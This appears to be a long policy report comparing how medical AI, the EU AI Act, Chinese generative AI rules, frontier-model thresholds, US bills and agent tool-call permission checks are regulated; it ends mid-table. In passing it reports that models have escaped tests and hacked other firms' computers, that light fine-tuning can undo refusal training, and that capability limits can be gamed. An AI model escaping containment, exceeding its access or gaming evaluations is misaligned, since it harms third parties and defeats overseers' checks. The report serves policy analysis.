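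Hospitals that develop AI for their own patients fall between research and commerce. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

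### Do the categories fit what goes into them?

UpDoc looks like a clear case of a capability in an ill-fitting category. The FDA cleared it under a regulation named "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator," which was written for lung tests but also covers drug-dose calculators. The name is harmless, but Innolitics notes that the regulation's text is sparse and, unlike newer categories created through De Novo decisions, has no detailed list of special controls. The regulation doesn't specifically require the maker of the next conversational dose calculator to prove that it records a patient's words correctly, though a reviewer can ask for proof.

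It is less clear that the category changed UpDoc's design. Innolitics advises companies to put fixed clinical logic behind the conversation unless they want to go through De Novo, so the category does put pressure on design. But the Stanford trial began in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and one of UpDoc's patents also leaves the dose to a fixed algorithm. A cautious engineer would probably not let a language model set insulin doses under any rules. UpDoc may already have had a design that suited the predicate route.

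Dexcom's products come closer to relabeling. In July 2026 the FDA admitted the company's Glucose Health Program to TEMPO as an aid in screening for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Like the 2024 wellness feature, the program gives people tailored guidance based on their glucose data. The most visible difference is the stated purpose, though the two may also differ technically. Even a change of wording can matter to users, since someone told they may have diabetes will act differently from someone given a tip about breakfast.

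The broadest effect may be on which products companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," with companies focusing on administrative work until the agency clarifies its requirements. This is one lawyer's impression, and hospitals might buy tools that reduce paperwork whatever the rules. Elad Walach, who runs the medical imaging company Aidoc, was less concerned, calling guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical.

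There is a good case for not requiring review of much of this software. A person who wants to know how dinner affected their blood sugar can get an answer immediately and cheaply, and a poor answer will usually do little harm. Requiring months of review for every such feature would keep many of them off the market and take reviewers away from riskier devices. The Chamber also argues that software that helps a patient prepare for a doctor's appointment is much less risky than software that recommends an immediate change of medication, even though patients use both.

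The case is much weaker for mental health. Steptoe notes that Harvard Business Review ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI in 2025. General chatbots still mostly fall outside device regulation because their makers do not sell them as treatment. SonderMind, another company in the TEMPO pilot, offers an app for anxiety and depression that is contraindicated for people who are suicidal or psychotic, MedTech Dive reports, but those people can still use a general chatbot. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. That would mean regulating products based on how people use them, whereas American device law mostly starts from the maker's stated purpose.

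## The EU AI Act: prohibitions with listed exceptions and lists of high-risk uses

Stated purpose also matters most under the EU's AI Act. A system's classification depends mainly on what its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, intends it to do. But the Act has no single default. It combines several:

| Use of AI | Starting rule | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|
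| Police identifying people by face in public places in real time | Forbidden | One of three listed purposes, plus a national law and an authorization |
| Inferring emotions from faces or voices at work or in education | Forbidden | A medical or safety reason |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants | Allowed if the system meets set requirements | An exemption for minor tasks |
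| Safety components of products under the laws listed in Annex I | Allowed if the system meets set requirements | Special treatment for some products, such as machinery |
| Most other uses | Allowed without approval | A new entry on one of the lists |

The requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Providers check their own compliance for most uses in Annex III, and only biometric systems can require an outside assessment. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will therefore have to prepare evidence of compliance before the sale, but no official has to approve the product.

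### Police face recognition and emotion recognition

Remote biometric identification means recognizing people by features such as their face or gait, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. Article 5 forbids the police to do this in real time in publicly accessible places, except for three purposes:

- searching for particular missing people, or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
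- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the crimes listed in Annex II

Within its narrow field, this is true default-deny. Annex II lists 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime, and the offense must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law. Fraud is not on the list, however large the sum. Even for a listed purpose, the police need a national law that permits the practice and authorization from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorization, but must request it within 24 hours. The Act has no equivalent of the vehicle exemption in Article 39, so a police force with a new purpose has to wait for legislators to add it.

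The matching test leaves the police some alternatives. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), following a fugitive through train stations by comparing people's gait with a stored profile is biometric identification, but following someone by their red scarf or searching for a license plate is not. A border gate that compares a traveler's face with their passport photograph only verifies a claimed identity, but it would identify people if it also compared the face with a criminal database. The real-time ban does not cover searching recordings after a crime, though a system used for this is high-risk.

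The red scarf exception is easy to defend because a suspect can take off a scarf, and using a camera to look for one cannot identify a stranger in a crowd. But the exception sometimes allows police to follow a person in real time when none of the three purposes applies.

Article 5 also forbids emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is generally high-risk but lawful under the Act. This ban also covers only systems that use biometric data. According to the European Commission, the way someone types counts as biometric data but the text does not, so an employer could break the ban by inferring emotions from employees' typing rhythm but not from the wording of their emails. Email analysis might still be high-risk as a way of monitoring staff, and data protection law would apply.

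Most systems allowed under an exception to a prohibition are still high-risk. If a hospital uses emotion recognition on its staff for a medical reason, the system must therefore meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### The prohibitions added in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans have applied since December 2, 2026, and the European Commission now counts nine prohibited practices.

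Unlike most of the Act, the new bans depend on more than a system's intended purpose. A provider may not sell an app designed to undress people in photographs, or a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks adequate safeguards against them. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

This episode shows how a default-permit list can lag behind a new capability. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council signed it about eight months later, which is quick for EU legislation. The new bans took effect almost five months after that. Until then, the AI Act did not specifically prohibit these apps, though other laws could. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission and British and Irish regulators had opened investigations into AI-generated sexualized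 images, such as those made by Grok, the AI tool on the social network X.

### How Article 6 classifies a system

A provider can work out the category of a system in six steps:

1. Check that the product is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Some ordinary software does not.
2. Check the prohibitions in Article 5. If one applies, the provider may not sell the system for that use.
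3. Check Annex I. The system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product.
4. Compare the intended purpose with the uses in Annex III. If neither annex covers the system, it is not high-risk.
5. If Annex III lists the use, check whether the system profiles people. If it does, it is high-risk.
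6. If it does not profile anyone, check the four conditions for an exemption in Article 6(3). If none applies, the system is high-risk.

The exemption covers a system that does one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a draft
- detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
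- performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files that someone will assess later

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. For example, software that handles visa applications performs a narrow procedural task if it sorts documents into fixed folders for identity papers and travel plans, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful," because the labels can influence the decision. A provider also cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to make the final decision.

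Meeting one condition is enough for the exemption, even if some risk remains, with no separate assessment of how dangerous the system is. This makes the exemption more predictable. But a provider whose system meets none of the conditions cannot avoid the high-risk classification by proving that the system is harmless. Cabral's proposal would allow this by letting providers rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-risk.

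Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Without the rule, there would be a large gap, since many of the uses in Annex III involve judging individuals. The rule can also apply to tools meant to make decisions fairer. An employer can use an exempt system to look for bias in anonymized records of past hiring, but the system becomes high-risk if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters.

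Much of this detail comes from guidelines that are still a draft. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2, 2026, but the draft did not appear until May 19. The consultation on it ended on July 23, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a help page for companies. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so as of early December. The final version will not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow it.

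### One recruitment tool, three designs

Annex III lists AI for recruiting or selecting people, including software that analyzes and filters job applications. A company that wants to sell such software to employers could design it in several ways:

| Design | What it does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Extracts degrees and past jobs from CVs and files them in a searchable database | Listed in Annex III but exempt |
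| Ranker | Scores applicants against the job description and names the top five | High-risk |
| Video ranker | Also infers applicants' enthusiasm from their faces and voices in interviews | Prohibited |

The organizer's provider must document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database, but it does not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The ranker's provider must meet all of them. The European Commission treats such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters are free to ignore its scores, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. Scoring applicants would probably also count as profiling, which alone would rule out the exemption. The video ranker breaks the ban on emotion recognition at work, since the Commission's separate guidelines on prohibited practices treat hiring as part of the workplace. If the company removed emotion recognition,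 the product would be high-risk but lawful.

The organizer and the ranker are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. The Commission exempts a CV database that recruiters can search, but it classes a tool as high-risk if it searches for people with, say, a certain number of years of experience and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the organizer for "five years of nursing" gets a very similar list. The draft also calls the organizer's work a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph for preparatory tasks. The final guidelines need to settle cases like this, because a company could plausibly describe many search tools as either organizers or rankers.

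Whether this entry in Annex III applies also depends on who uses the software. If the company sold its matching technology to jobseekers to rank vacancies, the product would fall outside the entry, because the employer would have no control over it and only the jobseeker would receive the results.

The categories give the company a reason to drop the scores and sell the organizer. Applicants might not benefit, because a recruiter with 2,000 CVs and no ranking may skim them and reject people for bad reasons, and the organizer's provider does not have to check for that. But a biased ranker could repeat the same mistake at every employer that buys it, which is a good reason to require testing.

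The company could not avoid the requirements by splitting the ranker into modules that each perform a minor task. The Commission would assess the modules together if their combined output materially influenced decisions about applicants.

### Agents and other systems with many purposes

An AI agent might book a flight, summarize a contract and screen job applicants for the same customer. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such agents, but it classifies the agent itself by its intended purpose, which may include many uses.

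The European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes about the system, including instructions, contracts and advertising. If a company presents its agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of its intended purpose and the agent is high-risk. This applies especially where the agent can do such work and customers can be expected to try it. Excluding hiring in the terms of service does not prevent this classification if the company's demonstration video shows the agent shortlisting candidates.

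The same treatment applies when a system is split among agents. One agent might extract facts from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third write interview invitations. Each task may look minor, but together the agents select people for a job, so the combined system is high-risk.

Under Article 25, an employer that changes an office agent's intended purpose to ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help with information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores this exclusion could therefore be responsible for documenting a system whose training it knows little about.

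This arrangement gives agent companies a strong reason to write careful exclusions, and perhaps to make their agents refuse certain tasks. It does little to close the gap that Cabral pointed out, because an agent's new abilities may fall outside every listed area.

### Products that already need approval

Annex I lists product laws that predate the AI Act. An AI system is high-risk under this annex only if the relevant product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical software in class IIa or above usually qualifies because a notified body has to certify it, while class I software generally does not. A maker that removes a feature to stay in class I, as Svempe's review suggests some might, could therefore avoid both outside certification and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply to systems classified under Annex I.

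The annex has two sections. The Act's requirements apply to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, alongside the product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, so legislators or the Commission have to write equivalent requirements into the product laws. Vehicle regulation therefore still governs the approval of automated cars.

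The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these should apply by August 2, 2028. For products still in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 which AI Act requirements it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Both changes should reduce duplicate paperwork, but they could also reduce protection, depending on how the Commission writes the rules.

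The Omnibus also clarified that software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. In a lift, for example, an AI system that detects a person in the doorway is a safety component. One that predicts which floor will be busiest probably is not, because a wrong prediction would only make people wait. If the same software also controlled the lift's speed, calling it a "performance optimizer" would not keep it out of the high-risk category, since a fault could injure someone.

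A product also no longer qualifies if the law requires outside assessment only because of a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### Amending the lists

Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses within Annex III's eight areas quickly, through a delegated act. The Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also use delegated acts to change the conditions for the exemption, so it can adjust both which uses are listed as high-risk and which systems are exempt.

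The Commission must review the prohibitions and the uses listed in Annex III every year. Every four years, starting in 2028, it must also consider whether Annex III needs new areas. Adding an area or a prohibition requires legislation.

The Omnibus suggests that legislation can sometimes be passed quickly. But the same law postponed the high-risk requirements, a delay many companies wanted, and public anger over sexualized images made the new bans hard to oppose. Legislators might take much longer to address a less visible risk.

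### New dates and the grace period for existing systems

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. A provider can therefore still sell employers an AI system that ranks job applicants without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although discrimination and data protection laws apply.

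The rules were delayed partly because companies lacked agreed technical standards for proving compliance. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system meets a requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonized standard. The European Parliament reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards, but the Parliament and Council chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around those dates, but they may have to comply before all the standards are ready.

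Under Article 111, if a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start to apply, the requirements cover it only after a significant change to its design. The European Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus that a provider that has sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling other units of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design remains unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on August 2, 2030, and the prohibitions apply to every system regardless of age.

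As written, the rule rewards leaving a design alone. A company that launches an applicant ranker in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches a better one in January 2028 would have to meet them all. The rule also gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline.

The incentive could also discourage safety improvements. If the first company discovered that its ranker gave women lower scores, it might need to retrain the model or redesign the scoring. If that counted as a significant design change, the fix would bring the whole system under the Act. Discrimination law would still give the company a strong reason to fix the problem, but the company might choose a small correction over a thorough redesign.

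How the rule applies depends largely on what counts as a "significant" change. Article 111 uses that term, while the Omnibus's explanatory text refers to a design that "remains unchanged." Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system. The explanation about units also fits a machine better than an online service, where thousands of customers may use one copy that the provider updates every week.

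Commercial pressure will limit how many companies freeze their designs to keep the exemption. Customers expect new features, suppliers retire old models, and a large employer may insist on a system that meets the requirements. The incentive to freeze a design is probably strongest for stable products with few competitors. The Annex III deadline is still a year away, so nobody can yet measure how many companies will do it.

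### How many systems are high-risk, and who decides

Good counts of systems in each category are scarce. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German organization that promotes the use of AI in business, examined 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5–15% when it proposed the law. The sample did not represent all AI in use, and the study predated the final text of the law. Still, the large unclear group suggests that classification depended about as much on the wording of the categories as on the systems themselves.

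The exemption in Article 6(3) drew a similar objection. In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organizations asked legislators to remove an earlier version, which they called a loophole because it would let a company decide for itself that the law did not apply to it. Legislators kept the exemption but limited it to the four conditions and excluded systems that profile people.

The case for exempting some products is strong. Without an exemption, software that schedules interviews or acknowledges applications might need the same documentation, testing and oversight as software that decides who gets an interview. That would cost money and do little to protect applicants.

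But the provider still makes the first decision, and it has a financial interest in the answer. National authorities can later review the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. They first have to find the system, which is why registration matters. The Commission proposed ending the registration of exempt systems, a change some businesses had hoped for. Paul Weiss reports that EU data protection bodies objected, and the Parliament and Council kept the requirement.

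The Omnibus shortened the public entry for a system whose provider claims an exemption. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to include a short summary of why the system qualifies. Authorities can request the full assessment from the provider. A rejected job applicant who looks up the employer's software can see that the provider claims an exemption and under which condition, but not the provider's explanation of why the system meets it.

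## General-purpose models: approval without a fixed intended use

A general-purpose model is the trained network behind products such as chatbots, coding tools and office agents. Its developer may sell access to thousands of other companies, so the model has no single intended use. The same is true of a chatbot that answers medical questions.

Regulators who want to control a general-purpose model itself have to sort it by something other than a fixed intended use. They have tried sorting models by who can use them, how much computation their training took, how much money their developers make and how well they do on tests.

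### China: services offered to the public

China sorts generative AI services mainly by audience. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any public chatbot could. In practice, this filing requirement works much like prior approval, because providers wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept the filing before they launch.

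A technical document of February 2024, known as TC260-003, explains what the provider must prove. It became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The provider writes its own banks of test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. It then draws a random sample from each bank:

| Test in the 2024 document | Size of the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
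|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot that refused everything would pass the second test but fail the third, which includes harmless questions about Chinese politics, history and culture. The provider therefore needs a model or filter that can distinguish questions it should refuse from those it should answer. The provider must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of its training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable.

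These tests mostly measure what a model will output. A model could pass all of them and still be able to break into a company's network.

The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and 346 by March 31, 2025, and has registered more since. An app that only calls a registered model needs just a lighter registration with a local office, and must display the model's name and number. This addresses the problem of many products sharing one model, because the model's registration carries some permission over to the products built on it. The master file that the FDA has suggested for medical software would let products share only evidence.

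Article 2 leaves out companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank's internal assistant and an app sold only abroad therefore need no registration. A very capable model can go without review if only a company's own engineers use it, even though a mediocre public chatbot must be reviewed.

Firms have an obvious reason to sell to businesses first, but no one appears to have counted those that stay away from the public to avoid the assessment. The rules have clearly affected timing. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but to everyone only on August 31, after it had approval. The rules have probably also affected design. In January 2025 *Wired* tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that the company's own app blocked some political answers that the same model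 gave when run elsewhere. Some political bias remained wherever the model ran, so DeepSeek had apparently put only part of its compliance into the service that the rules cover.

### Europe: a line at 10²⁵ operations

The EU sorts general-purpose models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. All providers have some duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Article 51 of the AI Act adds a category for models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

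For most language models, a standard approximation gives the total:

Training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

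A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the provider can release the model without waiting for permission. The system is therefore default-permit with duties, though since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and restrict a model's access to the market.

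Compute has advantages as a matching test. The developer can calculate it before training starts, so both sides know early which rules will apply, and it does not depend on how the model is advertised. The compute threshold also creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of business users.

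Training compute measures the effort that goes into a model, not what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world when they came out. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in model capabilities.

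Those models may still be above the EU threshold, which is ten times lower than 10²⁶ operations. The figure is a bigger problem for California, whose law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, applies only above 10²⁶. The EU threshold could soon have the same problem. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, well below the threshold. The Commission can lower the threshold, but each reduction would also bring in models that nobody considers dangerous.

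Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator therefore has to get the figure from the developer and needs some way to check it. Compute is still useful, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It works best as a quick first filter that regulators can use to choose which models to examine more closely.

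Training compute works less well as a test for modifications. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ additional operations. Ordinary customization uses far less, and a small fraction of that amount can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

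### Measuring what a model can do

If ability is what matters, regulators could measure it directly. OpenAI made one such proposal at the end of November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for standards to keep people in control of AI, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The yardstick they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

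Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it falls steadily as models improve, whereas an exam stops being informative once models get everything right.

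Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures in the December post and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company near the limit could keep improving its model without crossing it. The measure would also be easy to game because a company under a limit benefits from a bad score, and could get one by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interests here, but these are serious defects in any measure that decides what a company may build.

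Developers' own safety policies mostly rely on tests for particular dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare the groups' success rates. If the model makes little difference, it adds little risk of that kind. Such tests measure potential harm much more directly than counting operations does, but they are slow and cover only dangers that somebody thought to test.

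Tests are also becoming too easy to show what models cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers used to show that a model was safe by pointing to hard tasks it failed. By early 2026, models had near-perfect scores on many of these tasks, including the suite of timed tasks run by METR, a research group that evaluates AI. Such a score establishes a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, so a developer applying for approval would have to argue that its safeguards work, which is much harder to prove than inability.

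Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer, so a ten-point gain on a test may be a big improvement at one end of the scale and a small one at the other. This matters less for a fixed threshold, such as a rule to review every model that scores above 80, because the test only has to rank models correctly. A rule limiting how fast ability may grow would need equal units.

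An executive order of June 2, 2026 told US agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model." Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

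The order describes this as voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it is effectively licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had prompted much of the concern. Competitors that saw this may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

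Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to it, but also prevents them from knowing in advance whether a model will be covered. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as an open question. Because the benchmark tests cyber abilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at biology could fall outside the framework.

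### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier models as of early December 2026. None is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only one would require approval for every advanced model:

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | The government approves it | The new regulator, relying on independent testing organizations |
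| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Deploying a model that falls short of government safety standards | The model meets them and the government does not block it | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Nothing by default, but the government could block a dangerous model | The government lifts the block | The Commerce Department, relying on independent testing organizations |

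Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The current framework is voluntary, though developers may not be able to refuse it, and a statute would at least give them a law to cite.

The SAFE AI Act leaves less to the companies, even though it is not a pure licensing bill. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. This would close the gap in China's rules, since a developer may use a new model for months to write code and do research before any customer sees it. The draft would also let the government's AI testing center, CAISI, require limits on how fast a developer's models gain ability, or on the resources that go into them. Limits on the rate of gain would face Lewis's problem with units. Limits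 on resources would be easier to check but would miss gains from better algorithms.

The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. States could act sooner, because the bill's sponsors describe the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An earlier Senate draft would have let the government block models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

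Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, put developers in tiers, and each tier also had to meet the duties of the tiers below it. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders against a developer when catastrophe was imminent, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

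That version also defined a developer's spending on AI to include fine-tuning and security (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. Money is easy to audit, and a revenue test exempts small companies. It could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has trained a dangerous model but hasn't sold anything yet.

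MONITOR and FRONTIER depend on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would test models under government supervision. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "freezing" perfect rules will not work and that a competitive market of verifiers will. But developers in such a market may choose the verifier most likely to approve their models, just as a carmaker can apply to the most lenient approval authority. Trahan and Obernolte evidently saw this risk, because their July bill would have required Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

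### Arguments over prior approval

Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, argues that AI developers should not police themselves when their models have escaped from tests and broken into other firms' computers. The victims of such an attack never agreed to use the model, so they cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer product. Prior approval acts before the harm, whereas suing the developer afterward may not help much. A large enough disaster could cost more than the company owns, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), nobody can recall the copies.

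It is also more practical here than in most industries because so few companies are involved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. By comparison, the FDA authorized 86 AI medical devices in one quarter.

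But the same analysis warns that a review before release depends on the agency that carries it out, and CAISI would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind under a licensing law, officials would have to delay harmless models or approve models they had barely examined. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, a commentary on the June order, points out that the 90 days in the earlier draft would have been longer than a product cycle.

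Industry groups also object to the inspections. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said that an earlier draft's audits and data sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. That risk is a reason to control what auditors may copy and disclose, but a weak reason to have no auditors, since drug companies and carmakers regularly show regulators confidential designs.

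Another common charge is that approval protects the companies that already dominate the market. Large developers have asked for regulation. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models a few years ago, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation." They may sincerely fear their own technology, but they would also find the rules easier to bear than smaller companies would. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million.

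How much an approval requirement would favor established developers depends on where legislators set the threshold. A rule that covers only frontier developers would exempt the thousands of startups that build on other companies' models. It would most hurt a company trying to become the sixth frontier developer, which would face its first review just as it was spending most heavily on training, without the compliance staff or Washington contacts its rivals have. Public funding for the tests would reduce that disadvantage, but the company would still have to wait for approval.

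Approval also gives officials power over particular companies. Under the June order, the government helps choose which trusted partners get early access to a covered model, and the standard for deciding which models are covered is classified. A developer that has annoyed the administration could not easily show that it was treated worse than a competitor. Published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and a right to appeal in court would make favoritism harder, though some of the cyber tests would probably have to stay secret to be useful.

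## AI agents: permission lists checked at every action

Laws on general-purpose models apply mostly around the time of release. A company that turns such a model into an agent can also check each action the agent attempts. Agents act through tools, which are functions in other software that read a file, query a database, send an email or run a command. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. They argue that permission should depend on the individual tool call, because that is when a plan written in text has effects outside the model.

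### How software decides on a call

The language model inside an agent cannot open a file or send money by itself. It writes a proposed call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a file name or an amount. Separate software checks the tool and arguments against a list of rules, then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person. If the call is approved, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which proposes its next call.

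Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices under this policy:

| Rule | Tool | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Delete a file | Always |
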